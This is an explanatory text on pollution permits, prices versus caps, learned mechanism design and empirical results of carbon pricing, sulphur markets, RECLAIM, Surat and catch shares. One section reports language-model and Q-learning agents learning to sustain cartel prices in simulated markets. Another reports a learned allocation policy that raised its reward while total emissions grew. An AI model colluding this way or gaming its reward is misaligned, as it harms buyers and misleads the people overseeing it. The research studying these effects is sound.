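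A high price can be misleading too. When Ng and colleagues rewarded the learners for beating each other, refinery 1 won all five tranches in a sample run and refinery 2 produced nothing. Total output fell to 62 million litres, and the refineries' combined profit before permit payments fell by about $7 million a day. For the third tranche, refinery 1 paid $1.9 million for permits that earned it only $1 million, because its reward would have fallen by more if refinery 2 had won them. Each setting used the same random seed, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

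### When one trader is large

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analysed how a single large firm would manipulate a permit market. Suppose agents 1 and 2 start with 4 permits each, and agent 1 knows that agent 2 will sell at whatever price makes it indifferent. If agent 1 buys x permits, the price is 2 + x, so each extra permit raises the price of all the others it buys. Agent 1 therefore stops where

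6 − x = (2 + x) + x,

with its benefit from another unit on the left and the increase in its total bill on the right. It buys 1⅓ permits instead of 2, at a price of 3⅓ instead of 4. Welfare is 35.6 rather than 36. If agent 1 starts with all 8 permits, it does the opposite, selling too few at too high a price, and welfare is again 35.6.

If a trader is large enough to move the permit price, its market power disappears only if it starts with exactly the number of permits it would end up with under competition. The initial shares therefore matter in this case, but a planner who knew the right shares could assign them directly and wouldn't need the market.

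Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, surveys what changes when the planner sells permits by auction. If every bidder pays the same price per permit, large bidders have a reason to understate their demand, and the price can fall far below the competitive level. Montero's remedy refunds part of the payment, so that each bidder's net payment equals the benefit the other bidders lose because of its purchase, known as a Clarke pivot payment. In the reservoir, agent 2 loses a benefit of 8 because agent 1 buys 6 permits, so agent 1 pays 24 and gets 16 back. Agent 2 pays 8 and gets 2 back. Each agent then does best by bidding honestly, whatever the other bids.

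This protects against one bidder acting alone, but not against bidders who coordinate. The refineries' auction followed the same principle within each tranche, since the winner paid what the loser would have gained. Honest bidding is best in a single auction like this, but over five tranches a refinery may do better by letting its rival win now, because a rival with plenty of permits bids less for the next ones.

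### Do learning traders really collude?

A low permit price could come from a cartel, but it could also arise without any threats. If refinery 1 bids $8.4 million for a tranche and refinery 2 bids nothing, refinery 1 gets it free. Refinery 2 can't profit by outbidding refinery 1, because it would then have to pay $8.4 million. Two learners could reach this pattern by chance and stay in it.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed a test to tell the two cases apart. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compare its rival's next moves with those in the original. In a real cartel, the rival punishes the cheating agent enough to make cheating unprofitable. They tried the test in two simulated markets, one where firms set prices and one where traders buy and sell an asset.

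In the first market, Q-learners behaved like a cartel. When one cut its price, the other cut by 1.3 times as much a period later, and the first to cut lost money. In the asset market, Q-learners closed 86 per cent of the gap between competition and a cartel, but neither reacted when the other cheated, so cheating was profitable. They had stopped making aggressive trades too early, after bad luck made those trades look unprofitable.

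Results for language models were mixed. Small models trained against copies of themselves learned fixed habits that ignored the rival. Some models trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its price cuts. When Tran and Yu paired such models with their own copies, the pairs could sustain cartel profits. However, a model that cheated by cutting its price by 10 per cent lost money in only four of nine training runs, while a cut of about 16 per cent lost money in seven. Among models that had only been given instructions, one in nine punished cheating in the pricing market.

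Neither market involved permits, but a planner could run the same test on the refineries by copying the auction after the first tranche, making one refinery bid its full value, and checking whether the other retaliates. The result would affect the choice of remedy, because hiding bidders' identities and past results might break up a cartel that relies on punishment but would do little about two refineries that have each learned to bid low.

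### Harm in one place or at one time

A cap on the total doesn't control where the harm falls. Suppose agent 1 discharges next to a village's water intake and agent 2 discharges far away. The trade that raised welfare in the reservoir would increase pollution at the village from 4 units to 6 without breaking the cap. In Harvest, a limit on the total number of apples picked wouldn't stop agents from stripping one patch bare.

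The planner can issue separate permits for each place that needs protection, and Montgomery showed that such a system can also meet its targets at least cost. But Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982) point out that this gets complicated. With N monitored places, the planner has to run N markets, and an agent that pollutes several places must hold a permit for each. Each market also has fewer traders, which brings back Arrow's worry about markets with only one buyer and one seller.

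Saved permits cause a similar problem over time. Letting agents save permits is useful when the cap will tighten later, because they can spread the adjustment over several years. But in a reservoir with a cap of 8 units a year, agents that save 5 permits in the first year can discharge 13 units in the second. If the fish die out when discharge exceeds 12 units in a year, the agents can kill them without breaking the rules. The planner can prevent this by letting permits expire or by limiting how many the agents use in any one year.

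Storage also gives a large seller more power. Montero describes a numerical example in which a large firm and a group of small ones face the same costs and share a stock of saved permits. When the large firm owns the entire stock, it releases permits too slowly, which makes the starting price 55 per cent higher than under competition and the total cost of meeting the cap 28 per cent higher. When the small firms own the stock, the large firm would like to hold the price down by buying little, but the small firms expect it to buy more later and wait for a better price. The extra cost is then only 7 per cent.

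### Restraint that frees permits for others

Suppose agent 2's owner stops all of its discharges out of concern for the water users. Under a penalty of 4 per unit, agent 1 stays at 6 units, and the damage falls from 16 to 9. Under the cap, agent 2 has 2 spare permits. If it sells them, agent 1 uses them, the price drops from 4 to 2, and the water is as dirty as before. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed pushes another part up.

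*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) finds the same mechanism in trade policy. A country sets a minimum for its own production and requires importers to hold certificates. If another country tries to undermine that minimum with hidden subsidies, the price of certificates rises and production stays on target. Kranz treats this as a strength, and it can be one for pollution too. If agent 1 became greedier, a cap would hold the total at 8, whereas a fixed penalty would let it rise.

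Voluntary restraint reduces total discharge only if someone takes the spare permits out of use. Tietenberg notes that environmental groups have bought and retired permits under the American sulphur dioxide programme. If agent 2 cancels its 2 permits, total discharge falls to 6, the same as under the penalty. A designer who trains one agent to be considerate in a capped commons would likewise have to stop it from selling its unused permits. The problem doesn't arise if the cap is so loose that the agents already have permits to spare.

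### Learned permit allocation

A program can also learn how to hand out the permits. *Carbon Market Simulation with Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the simulated economy from *The AI Economist* for this purpose. Five firms produce goods, invest in cleaner production, build green energy projects and trade carbon credits. In each period, the program, acting as the government, decides how much of the remaining credit budget to release and how to split it among the firms. A firm that emits more than its credits allow pays a penalty, so the cap is less strict than the one in the reservoir.

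The government program's reward was

productivity × equality × exp(−c × excess emissions),

where c sets the weight on the climate. Wang and colleagues compared the learned policy with simpler rules, including ones that allocate credits by the size of the firm. Under the learned policy, firms built many more green projects, produced more and exceeded their credits less. But their total emissions were higher.

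This could count as success because the reward penalises only emissions above a firm's credits. The program can therefore increase its reward by giving credits to firms that would otherwise exceed their limits, whether or not the air gets cleaner. To address the harm itself, the reward would have to include total emissions. Wang and colleagues chose the simulation's settings without real market data, and they advise against using the learned policies in practice.

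Other simulations concentrate on the firms. Welsh, Grover and Jaimungal (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets*, model Canadian firms that exceed their emission limits. These firms can pay a penalty, buy credits from another firm, or earn credits by funding a project that reduces or captures emissions. They use a form of deep Q-learning to estimate the market's equilibrium, and find that firms save a good deal of money by following it. The benefit to the climate depends on whether the projects cut emissions that would otherwise have occurred, which the trading strategies do not determine.

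*Mean-Field Model for Pollution Abatement via Cap and Trade Mechanism* (Bonesini and Lanaro, 2026) solves the regulator's problem mathematically, without learning agents. The regulator continually adjusts how many permits it auctions, weighing lower emissions against lost output. The model assumes that no firm is large enough to influence the price. That is reasonable for a market with thousands of firms, but the two refineries, each learning only from its own profit, cut the price from $747 to about $100.

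## Choosing between a price and a cap

A planner who knows the agents' benefits and the damage can reach the reservoir's optimum with either a price or a cap. A charge of 4 per unit brings total discharge down to 8, and a cap of 8 brings the permit price to 4. Weitzman noted in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that economists tended to favour prices while everyone else favoured direct limits. Theory supported neither preference, because a planner needs the same information to set the right price or the right quantity. One instrument can outperform the other only when the planner gets something wrong.

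### Misjudging the benefits

Suppose each unit of discharge is worth 2 more to each agent than the planner assumed, so their marginal benefits are 12 − x1 and 8 − x2. The best total is now 10, where marginal benefit and marginal damage are both 5. If the planner has set a price of 4, the agents discharge 8 and 4, for a total of 12, which is 2 units too many. If the planner has set a cap of 8, they stay at 6 and 2, and the total is 2 units too low, although another unit would be worth 6 to either of them.

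The loss is half the error in the total, multiplied by the gap between marginal benefit and marginal damage at that total. Here it is ½ × 2 × 2 = 2 for both instruments, which tie because of the slope of the damage curve. The table adds a steeper curve and a flat one, both with a marginal damage of 4 at a total of 8, so the planner would choose the same price and cap in every row.

| Marginal damage | Best total | Total under a price of 4 | Loss from the price | Loss from a cap of 8 |
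|---|---|---|---|---|
| X/2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| X − 4 | 9.33 | 12 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 at any total | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price over a cap is

σ²(c − b) / (2c²),

where c is the slope of the agents' combined marginal benefit, b is the slope of marginal damage, and σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal benefit. In the reservoir, c is ½, because the total falls by 2 whenever the price rises by 1. If the true benefits are equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below the planner's estimate, σ² is 4. The formula then gives 0, −4 and 4 for the three rows, which matches the differences between the losses.

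The formula combines two effects. Under a price, agents discharge more when discharging is unusually valuable and less when it isn't, which is worth σ²/(2c) to them on average. But these swings also raise average damage by bσ²/(2c²), because the extra units in a high year do more harm than the missing units in a low year would have. If marginal damage is constant, b is zero and the second effect disappears.

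An error about the damage affects both instruments equally, as long as it is unrelated to the error about benefits. The agents respond to the price or the cap, not to the damage, so the total is 8 and the loss is the same under both.

### Thresholds and steady harms

A threshold is an extreme case of a steep damage curve. Suppose the reservoir's fish die once total discharge exceeds 12. If the planner sets a price of 4 but has underestimated benefits by 2 per unit, the total reaches 12 and the fish just survive. With an error of 3, the total reaches 14 and they die, while an enforced cap keeps it at 8. Weitzman's example of a threshold is the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. A price suits harms where each unit does about the same damage whatever the total, like the orange mushrooms in *SocialJax*.

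When marginal damage is constant, a planner can set a price without knowing the agents' benefits. The planner may still need to know them to decide whether to charge at all, as Dipasquale, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) show in *Prices Versus Quantities Revisited*. In the flat-damage row, with the benefits the planner originally assumed, a charge of 4 cuts discharge from 16 to 8 and raises welfare by 16. If the meters cost 20, the planner should not impose the charge, but can't work this out without predicting how far the agents would cut back. According to the paper, this is why planning for London's congestion charge shifted over four decades from measuring the harm of traffic to predicting how much traffic a charge would remove. The system was so expensive to run that only a large reduction in traffic could justify it.

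The agents' own curve matters too, because if c is small, a small error in the price changes the total enormously. Harvest comes close to this case, since each apple gives a reward of 1 however many the agent has already eaten. Ignoring the time spent walking, a uniform charge of 0.9 per apple would stop nobody, and a charge of 1.1 would stop everyone. A cap on the apples taken from each patch doesn't need such fine tuning. Weitzman thought that prices could fail disastrously in more situations than caps could, and that planners would often choose caps to avoid very bad mistakes.

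He also found a strong argument for prices over fixed quotas. Suppose the planner has underestimated agent 1's marginal benefit by 2 and overestimated agent 2's by 2. The best discharges are then 8 and 0. A price of 4 produces these discharges, while quotas of 6 and 2 leave welfare 4 lower. Tradable permits avoid this loss because agent 2 sells both of its permits to agent 1. With trading, only the average error across the agents matters, and in a large group independent errors mostly cancel.

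### Harm that builds up

When waste accumulates, a mistake in this year's discharge stays in the water. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extend Weitzman's formula by multiplying b, now the slope of each year's marginal damage as the stock grows, by two factors. One measures how long an error persists. For a damage slope that stays constant over time, it is

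(1 + r) / (1 + r − (1 − δ)²),

where r is the discount rate and δ is the share of the stock that disappears each year. If r is 5 per cent and the waste never decays, the factor is 21. If a tenth decays each year, it is about 4.4. The other factor exceeds 1 when a year of unexpectedly high benefits tends to follow another, because the errors then add up instead of cancelling. Both factors favour a cap.

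Yet Newell and Pizer find that a price on greenhouse gases brings several times the net benefit of a cap. One year's emissions are tiny compared with the stock already in the air, so marginal damage hardly changes over the range of totals firms might emit that year, and even a large multiple of that slope would be small. They also find that a damage curve steep enough to justify a cap would justify drastic cuts. If the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40 per cent, a price is generally better, unless the stock is less than twenty times the yearly flow or the costs and benefits of control diverge quickly. The exception for small stocks probably covers many fisheries, where boats can catch a large part of the stock in one season.

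Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, challenge the climate result. They accept that the damage curve is nearly flat, but argue that an invention moves the whole curve. If firms find a cheaper way to avoid emissions, they will emit less for decades. The future stock will be smaller, and a tonne emitted today will do less harm on top of it. The benefit of emitting and the harm from emitting therefore fall together. A price does better only if

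b/c < 1 − 2φ,

where φ is the shift in marginal damage for each unit of shift in marginal benefit, and b now measures how fast the whole future damage from a tonne rises with emissions. When φ is above ½, a cap wins even if the damage curve is perfectly flat. The reservoir shows the effect in one period. If marginal benefits and marginal damage both turn out 2 higher than expected, the best total is still 8. The cap is exactly right, and a price of 4 loses 8.

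Slow adoption makes φ larger, because this year's costs reflect only part of an invention's eventual effect. In Karp and Traeger's main calibration, a tax is better than a cap if firms adopt more than about 30 per cent of an innovation within a five-year policy period. They estimate that actual adoption is also about 30 per cent, so the two instruments perform almost equally well. If the planner discounts future welfare by 0.5 per cent a year instead of 1.5, the cap is better at any speed of adoption. The once-standard view that a tax is the better instrument for climate damage therefore depends on a disputed discount rate and on how fast technology spreads.

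Planners also revise their policies. Pizer and Prest (2020), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, consider permits that agents can move between years, so today's permit price reflects what agents expect the planner to do later. Suppose the reservoir agents know that their benefits have risen by 2, and that the planner will learn this before next year and aim for the correct permit price of 5. If agents can borrow next year's permits, the price rises to 5 at once, and this year's total is 10, the optimum. The planner then issues 12 permits next year, so that 10 remain after agents repay the 2 they borrowed. A fixed charge would have stayed at 4 until the revision.

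The advantage disappears if the agents expect a bad revision. If they think lobbying will push next year's permit price down to 2, this year's price also falls to 2 and they discharge 16. Pizer and Prest estimate that, for climate policy, permits of this kind are worth $2 billion more than a price over five years, but that political noise could make a price the better choice.

### A cap with a floor and a ceiling

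A planner can also combine a price and a cap. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed issuing a fixed number of permits, selling more at a ceiling price, and setting a price floor by paying agents a set amount for each permit they leave unused.

Suppose the reservoir's planner issues 8 permits with a price floor of 3 and a price ceiling of 5. If benefits are 2 higher than expected, the permit price would rise to 6 without the ceiling. With it, the agents buy 2 extra permits at 5 and discharge 10. If benefits are 2 lower, the price would drop to 2 without the floor. With it, the agents leave 2 permits unused and discharge 6. Both totals are optimal. With an error of only 1, neither limit changes the outcome and the scheme loses ½, as an ordinary cap would. If marginal damage is constant, a price alone does as well as any combination of price and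 cap.

More steps bring the scheme closer to the damage curve. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets*, suggest an auction in which the planner offers more permits as the price rises. In the reservoir example, the planner would sell a total of X permits only at a price of at least X/2. Honest bidding then leads to the optimum whatever the agents' benefits are, so the planner needs to know the damage function but doesn't need to forecast benefits. Two large bidders would have a reason to understate their demand, as with any price that agents can influence.

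This auction also weakens the waterbed effect, in which one agent's restraint under a cap frees permits for others. If agent 2 stops discharging, agent 1 buys 6⅔ permits instead of all 8. Burtraw and colleagues found in experiments that such a supply schedule made permit prices less volatile.

Karp and Traeger's *Smart Cap* reaches a similar result with a different method. The number of certificates is fixed, but the emissions each one allows depend on its market price.

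California's carbon market shows how badly planners can misjudge the price. According to *Cap and invest and environmental integrity*, an opinion piece in Capitol Weekly, a 2023 study for the state's regulator projected that permits could reach the price ceiling, currently $95, as early as 2025. The November 2025 auction closed at $28.32, just above the floor of $25.87. If the price had reached the ceiling, the state would have sold extra permits, and emissions could have exceeded the cap. A price ceiling is therefore poorly suited to a harm with a threshold, unless the planner also limits the number of extra permits.

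### The multiplier as a learned price

Weitzman observed that his comparison of prices and quantities becomes irrelevant if the planner can adjust the instrument continually and the agents respond at once. Training in a simulation comes fairly close to these conditions, and designers there usually impose a cap by learning a price.

In a constrained decision problem, agents maximise their expected reward while keeping an expected cost within a budget. The cost can be the harm itself or, in the reservoir, total discharge. The standard method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a number called a Lagrange multiplier, and updates λ as training proceeds:

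λ ← λ + η × (measured cost − budget), but never below zero.

The step size η determines how strongly λ reacts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

In the reservoir example, the budget is 8, the step size is 0.25, and the agents settle after each update. When λ is 0 they discharge 16, which is 8 over budget, so λ rises by 0.25 × 8 = 2. It then rises to 3, 3.5 and so on towards 4, like the charge that moved a quarter of the way towards the measured marginal damage each time. The planner finds the Pigouvian penalty by measuring only total discharge, without using the agents' benefits or the damage function.

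But the planner needed both to know that the budget should be 8. The multiplier is a permit price, and it equals the Pigouvian penalty only when the cap is right. If benefits are 2 higher than expected, λ rises to 6 to hold the total at 8, while the correct penalty is 5. With a mistaken budget of 12, λ would converge just as smoothly to 2.

One way to choose a better budget is to see how much reward would be lost under each possible limit. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent learns its own multiplier during training. Afterwards, the researchers set the multiplier by hand to a range of values and record the reward and the cost at each one. This reveals the whole trade-off without retraining the model.

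A common multiplier also does not determine how heavily to penalise each agent. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, let a program learn each agent's share of the penalty. With N agents, agent i loses N·λ·ρᵢ for each unit of the shared cost, where the shares ρᵢ sum to 1. The program trains copies of the agents for a few updates under a set of shares, measures the copies' total reward, and adjusts the shares to increase it.

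In the reservoir, equal shares are best for the same reason that permit trading is efficient. Shares of ¼ and ¾ would still give a total of 8, but agent 1 would discharge all of it and the agents' benefit would fall from 52 to 48. Unequal shares can help when agents also affect one another in ways the constraint doesn't cover, or when equal penalties leave them stuck. Cao and colleagues describe two robots that both wait at a narrow corridor. When the robot without an urgent package bears more of the collision penalty, it gives way. In four simulated tasks with 3 to 400 agents, learned shares raised average welfare by up to 29 per cent over equal shares and separate multipliers. In one of the tasks, Harvest, the agents made better use of their budget. The averages come from only three to six training runs per task.

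To update the agents' policies, *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides the shared cost among particular agents and moments. It still updates the multiplier from the undivided total, so the division doesn't change how the method measures compliance with the cap.

### Overshoots and averages

In the reservoir run, the total was 16, 12, 10 and then 9, above the budget at every step. If the fish die when the total exceeds 12, the first step kills them before the multiplier has risen enough to prevent it. A charge raised from zero has the same problem. It is therefore safer to start the multiplier too high than too low.

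The multiplier can also oscillate, as a charge does when the planner adjusts it too far each time. With a step size of 1, λ eventually alternates between 2 and 6, and the total between 12 and 4. Even the smaller step of 0.25 overshoots if the agents react one update late. λ then goes 2, 4, 5, 5, 4.5, 4, 3.75, because it keeps rising while the agents are still responding to an older value. Learning agents nearly always lag this way. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

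A smaller step helps but takes longer. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), the multiplier is guaranteed to reach the right value only if the steps shrink over time, and with a fixed step it stays near that value. Other researchers use a PID controller, borrowed from control engineering. The plain update tracks only the accumulated excess, but a PID controller also reacts to the current excess and how fast it is changing, so it can start lowering the price before the total has fallen below the budget. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation during training.

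Even a settled multiplier usually limits only the average. The alternating totals of 4 and 12 average 8, so they meet an average budget, but their average damage is 20 instead of 16. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, point out that limits on expected cost may allow violations in individual runs. They study a simulated mobile network in which each base station has an energy budget and each user can switch stations only a limited number of times. The system must stay within both budgets in every run, so it blocks any action that would exceed one, whatever the learned prices are.

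The prices still matter, because a station that uses up its energy early has to stay off later. Jeong and colleagues compare multipliers that change after each episode with prices that change at every time step. The per-step prices nearly reached their final performance after one training episode. But they start low and rise gradually, so under tight budgets the stations could use too much energy before the price was high enough to restrain them. Rescaling the per-step prices removed much of the gap with the per-episode multipliers, which needed more training to learn how to spread the budget.

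## What taxes, permits and catch shares have achieved

Governments can't adjust a price at every time step, and they usually set a tax or a cap and leave it in place for years. They also can't replay a year without the policy, so economists estimate its effect by comparing the polluters or fisheries it covers with similar ones outside it. They have done this for carbon prices, permit markets and fishing quotas, and in one case a regulator assigned factories to a market at random.

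### Carbon prices

Eighty-seven policies now put a direct price on carbon, covering nearly 30 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions (World Bank, *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026*, 2026). The average price is nearly $21 a tonne (World Bank, *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions*, 2026). In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190, nine times the average price.

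A price that is far too low can still do some good. In the reservoir, a charge of about 0.44 per unit, a ninth of the correct one, would cut total discharge by only 5.5 per cent, from 16 to 15.1. It would still raise welfare from 4 to about 10.7, because the agents first give up the units worth almost nothing to them.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on real prices. It pools 80 studies that estimated emissions with and without a carbon price, covering 21 schemes. Introducing a price reduced emissions by 10.4 per cent on average. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results more readily than null ones lowers the average to 6.8 per cent. Nearly half of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but excluding them hardly changed the average.

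Higher prices did not go with larger cuts across schemes.

| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Estimated cut in emissions, before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants in the north-eastern US | $3 | 21% |
| Chinese pilot markets | under $8 | 13.1% |
| British Columbia's tax | $18 | 5.4% |
| EU trading system | $20 | 7.3% |

The price still matters, since fuel use within a single country falls when fuel gets more expensive. But cutting emissions was probably cheaper in China, and the American scheme started just as shale gas made it cheap to replace coal, so a planner can't copy a price from one setting and expect the same cut in another. The review also found no clear difference between taxes and permit markets, and fewer than ten of its studies covered schemes with average prices above $30.

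Sweden is one of the few places with a high carbon price. It began taxing carbon in 1991 at $30 a tonne and raised the rate to $109 by 2004. Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, compared Swedish transport with a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted mixture of countries without such taxes whose transport emissions had followed the same path before 1990. Sweden's emissions were almost 11 per cent lower than the mixture's. Part of that cut came from a 25 per cent sales tax that Sweden put on fuel at about the same time. In an earlier version, *Cars, carbon taxes and CO2 emissions* (2017), Andersson attributes a 6.3 per cent reduction to the carbon tax alone. Yu (2024), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions: A Replication*, reworked the analysis and found a reduction of 7.7 per cent for Sweden. The same method gave 2.4 per cent for Norway, too small to distinguish from no effect.

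The Swedish tax was easy to run because nobody had to measure exhaust. Burning a litre of petrol releases 2.323 kilos of carbon dioxide, so taxing petrol at the pump taxes the emissions, and collecting the tax costs about 0.1 per cent of the revenue. The tax was weaker elsewhere. From 1993 the government charged industry only a quarter of the general rate, to protect its competitiveness, and it exempted fuel for power stations.

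Australia's carbon tax took effect in 2012, and a new government repealed it two years later. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found only studies of it with a high risk of bias, so it is unclear whether emissions fell while it lasted. Canada ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025, which was the main reason global carbon tax revenue fell by 20 per cent that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

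### Why firms cut emissions when permits were worthless

The EU's emissions trading system opened in 2005. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) evaluated it by matching 149 regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones. Similar firms can be treated differently because the system covers any site able to burn fuel at a rate of 20 megawatts or more. Of two firms with 30 megawatts in total, one with sites of 25 and 5 has to take part, while one with two sites of 15 doesn't. Relative to their matches, the regulated firms cut emissions by 14 per cent in 2005–07 and by 16 per cent in 2008–12, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. They did this mostly by investing in cleaner production, and there was no sign that they had moved polluting production elsewhere.

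The first of these figures is surprising, because the cap for 2005–07 was too high to force any cuts. Few countries had collected accurate emissions data before the market opened. When the first data arrived in April 2006, the permit price halved, and by the end of 2007 the permits were almost worthless. But permits for 2008 onwards still traded at 15 to 20 euros. A firm choosing equipment that will last for decades has good reason to look at the later price, which probably explains why firms cut emissions anyway.

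Results from other countries are less encouraging. Colmer and colleagues cite studies that found cuts in Norway but none in Germany. When a cap binds, a power station can use the permits that a French factory no longer needs. The French comparison is good evidence that firms respond to a carbon price, but it doesn't measure how far Europe's total emissions fell.

### Permits for local pollution

In 1990 the US Congress created the first large permit market, for sulphur dioxide, to reduce acid rain. Power plants began trading in earnest in 1995, and almost all of them complied with the rules. Every plant had to measure its emissions continuously. A plant without enough permits paid $2,000 for each excess ton, when permits usually cost less than $200, and lost one permit for each excess ton from its supply for the next year.

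The estimated savings from the market are smaller than its reputation suggests. In *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000) estimated that trading could eventually save $700–800 million a year compared with a uniform emission standard, but that plants missed most of the available gains in the first two years. Costs had fallen mainly because low-sulphur coal became cheaper and technology improved. These figures depend on a model of what plants would have done under other rules, because the programme left few comparable plants outside it.

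Permit trading also changed where pollution was emitted. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2018) estimated that in 2002 trading saved about $200 million but raised health damage by $2.4 billion compared with no trading. Plants west of the Mississippi had sold permits to eastern plants, whose smoke reached many more people. The permits treated a ton of pollution as equally harmful everywhere, although the harm varied greatly by location.

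A later market for nitrogen oxides, which ran from 2003 to 2008 in the eastern United States, did better. It capped emissions only from May to September, when they contribute most to ozone. *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market* (Deschenes and Weber, 2025) therefore combines comparisons of emissions before and after the market began, inside and outside the region, and between summer and the rest of the year. Monthly emissions fell by 28 per cent. The cuts cost about $413 million, while requiring every coal unit to cut by the same percentage would have cost around six times as much. Earlier research valued the market's benefits at roughly that higher amount, $2.5 billion, so the same cut might barely have been worth making without trading.

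Trading in this market didn't systematically move pollution to places where it did more harm. The plants that could cut cheaply were no more or less dangerous to people downwind than the others, and air quality improved about as much as it would have under uniform cuts. A planner can't count on this result, because it depends on where the cheap cuts are.

### Glut and shortage in Los Angeles

Assessments of RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market for nitrogen and sulphur oxides that opened in 1994, have been mixed. Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, matched its plants with similar Californian plants that stayed under conventional rules and found that nitrogen oxide emissions were about 20 per cent lower at the RECLAIM plants. Moore (2003), in *RECLAIM: Southern California's Failed Experiment With Air Pollution Trading*, quotes a newspaper report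 that businesses had cut emissions by only 16 per cent by 2001, much less than planned. These findings are compatible, because a market can miss its targets and still do better than the rules it replaced.

The price of permits was unstable. The regulator had issued so many that the cap didn't bind until 1999, and cheap permits gave firms little reason to install cleaner equipment. Then California's electricity crisis made the power plants run more, and firms hadn't been able to save permits from earlier years. The price per ton rose from about $2,000 in January 2000 to more than $120,000 in March 2001. The regulator took fourteen power producers out of the market and charged them $15,000 for each excess ton instead. By 2002 the price was below $2,000 again. Fowlie and colleagues also cite evidence that some power producers deliberately overpaid for permits so that they could push up the price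 of electricity.

There is little evidence that emissions trading made poor neighbourhoods worse off overall, as opponents had feared, but the gains were probably unequal. Fowlie and colleagues found no significant link between the change in a plant's emissions and the income or ethnicity of the people around it, though their comparison doesn't account for where the wind carries the pollution. Deschenes and Weber describe a study that does, which found larger improvements in richer areas, gains for Black residents relative to white ones, and losses for Hispanic residents. Mansur and Sheriff, in *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low-Income and Minority Communities?*, conclude that trading benefited every group compared with conventional rules, though white and upper-income residents ended up with the better distributions of pollution.

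Plant closures later created another surplus of permits. In 2017 the regulator decided to return to conventional rules, as LexBlog's *SCAQMD's Historic RECLAIM Program Sunset Faces Questions on the Horizon* (2019) recounts. The regulator's staff had earlier argued, in *RECLAIM: Key Lessons Learned*, that well-designed permit markets were still worth using alongside such rules.

### A randomised market in Surat

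The clearest evidence comes from Surat, an Indian city of 7 million people. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues helped the state regulator there fit 318 coal-burning plants with monitors that measure soot and dust continuously (*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, 2025). The regulator then randomly assigned 162 plants to a permit market and kept the other 156 under the existing rules, with occasional inspections and a limit on the concentration of pollution in the smoke. Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others. They held enough permits to cover their emissions 99 per cent of the time, whereas only 66 per cent of plants had met the concentration limit before the experiment. Trading also reduced the running costs of controlling pollution by an estimated 11 per cent for the same total emissions.

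Several details of the design probably mattered:

- **The fine exceeded the gain from cheating.** A plant paid 200 rupees for each kilo not covered by a permit, while bids in the first trading period averaged about 13 rupees. The regulator took the fine from a deposit that the plant had paid in advance, and it fined a couple of plants early on.
- **Switching off the monitor didn't pay.** The regulator filled gaps in a plant's data with estimates that became harsher as more data went missing.
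- **The cap came down.** The regulator first set it at 280 tons a month, assuming that every plant ran at full capacity with the dirtiest legal smoke. The monitors showed that this was too loose, and the regulator lowered it in steps to 170.

In an earlier randomised trial, plants with monitors polluted as much as plants without them, because the law didn't allow the regulator to punish a plant based on its monitor's readings. The market experiment changed the cap, the enforcement and the right to trade at once, so we can't tell how much of the cut in pollution came from each, though the lower cost came mainly from trading.

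In an older market in Chile, the regulator couldn't monitor soot, so it capped the capacity of boilers instead. Plants therefore got no credit for installing a filter or switching to a cleaner fuel, although these were the cheap ways to pollute less. The market eventually ended.

### Catch shares

When a fishery has only a total cap, boats tend to race, since each keeps whatever it lands before the season closes. A catch share gives each boat, person or group a fixed fraction of the allowed total, so others can't take that fraction while the holder waits. Alaska's halibut fleet used to take a year's catch in a few openings of a day or two. After Alaska introduced individual shares in 1995, the season lasted about eight months. *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared 39 American fisheries, before and after they adopted catch shares, with individually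 matched fisheries that didn't, and found strong evidence that catch shares lengthen seasons.

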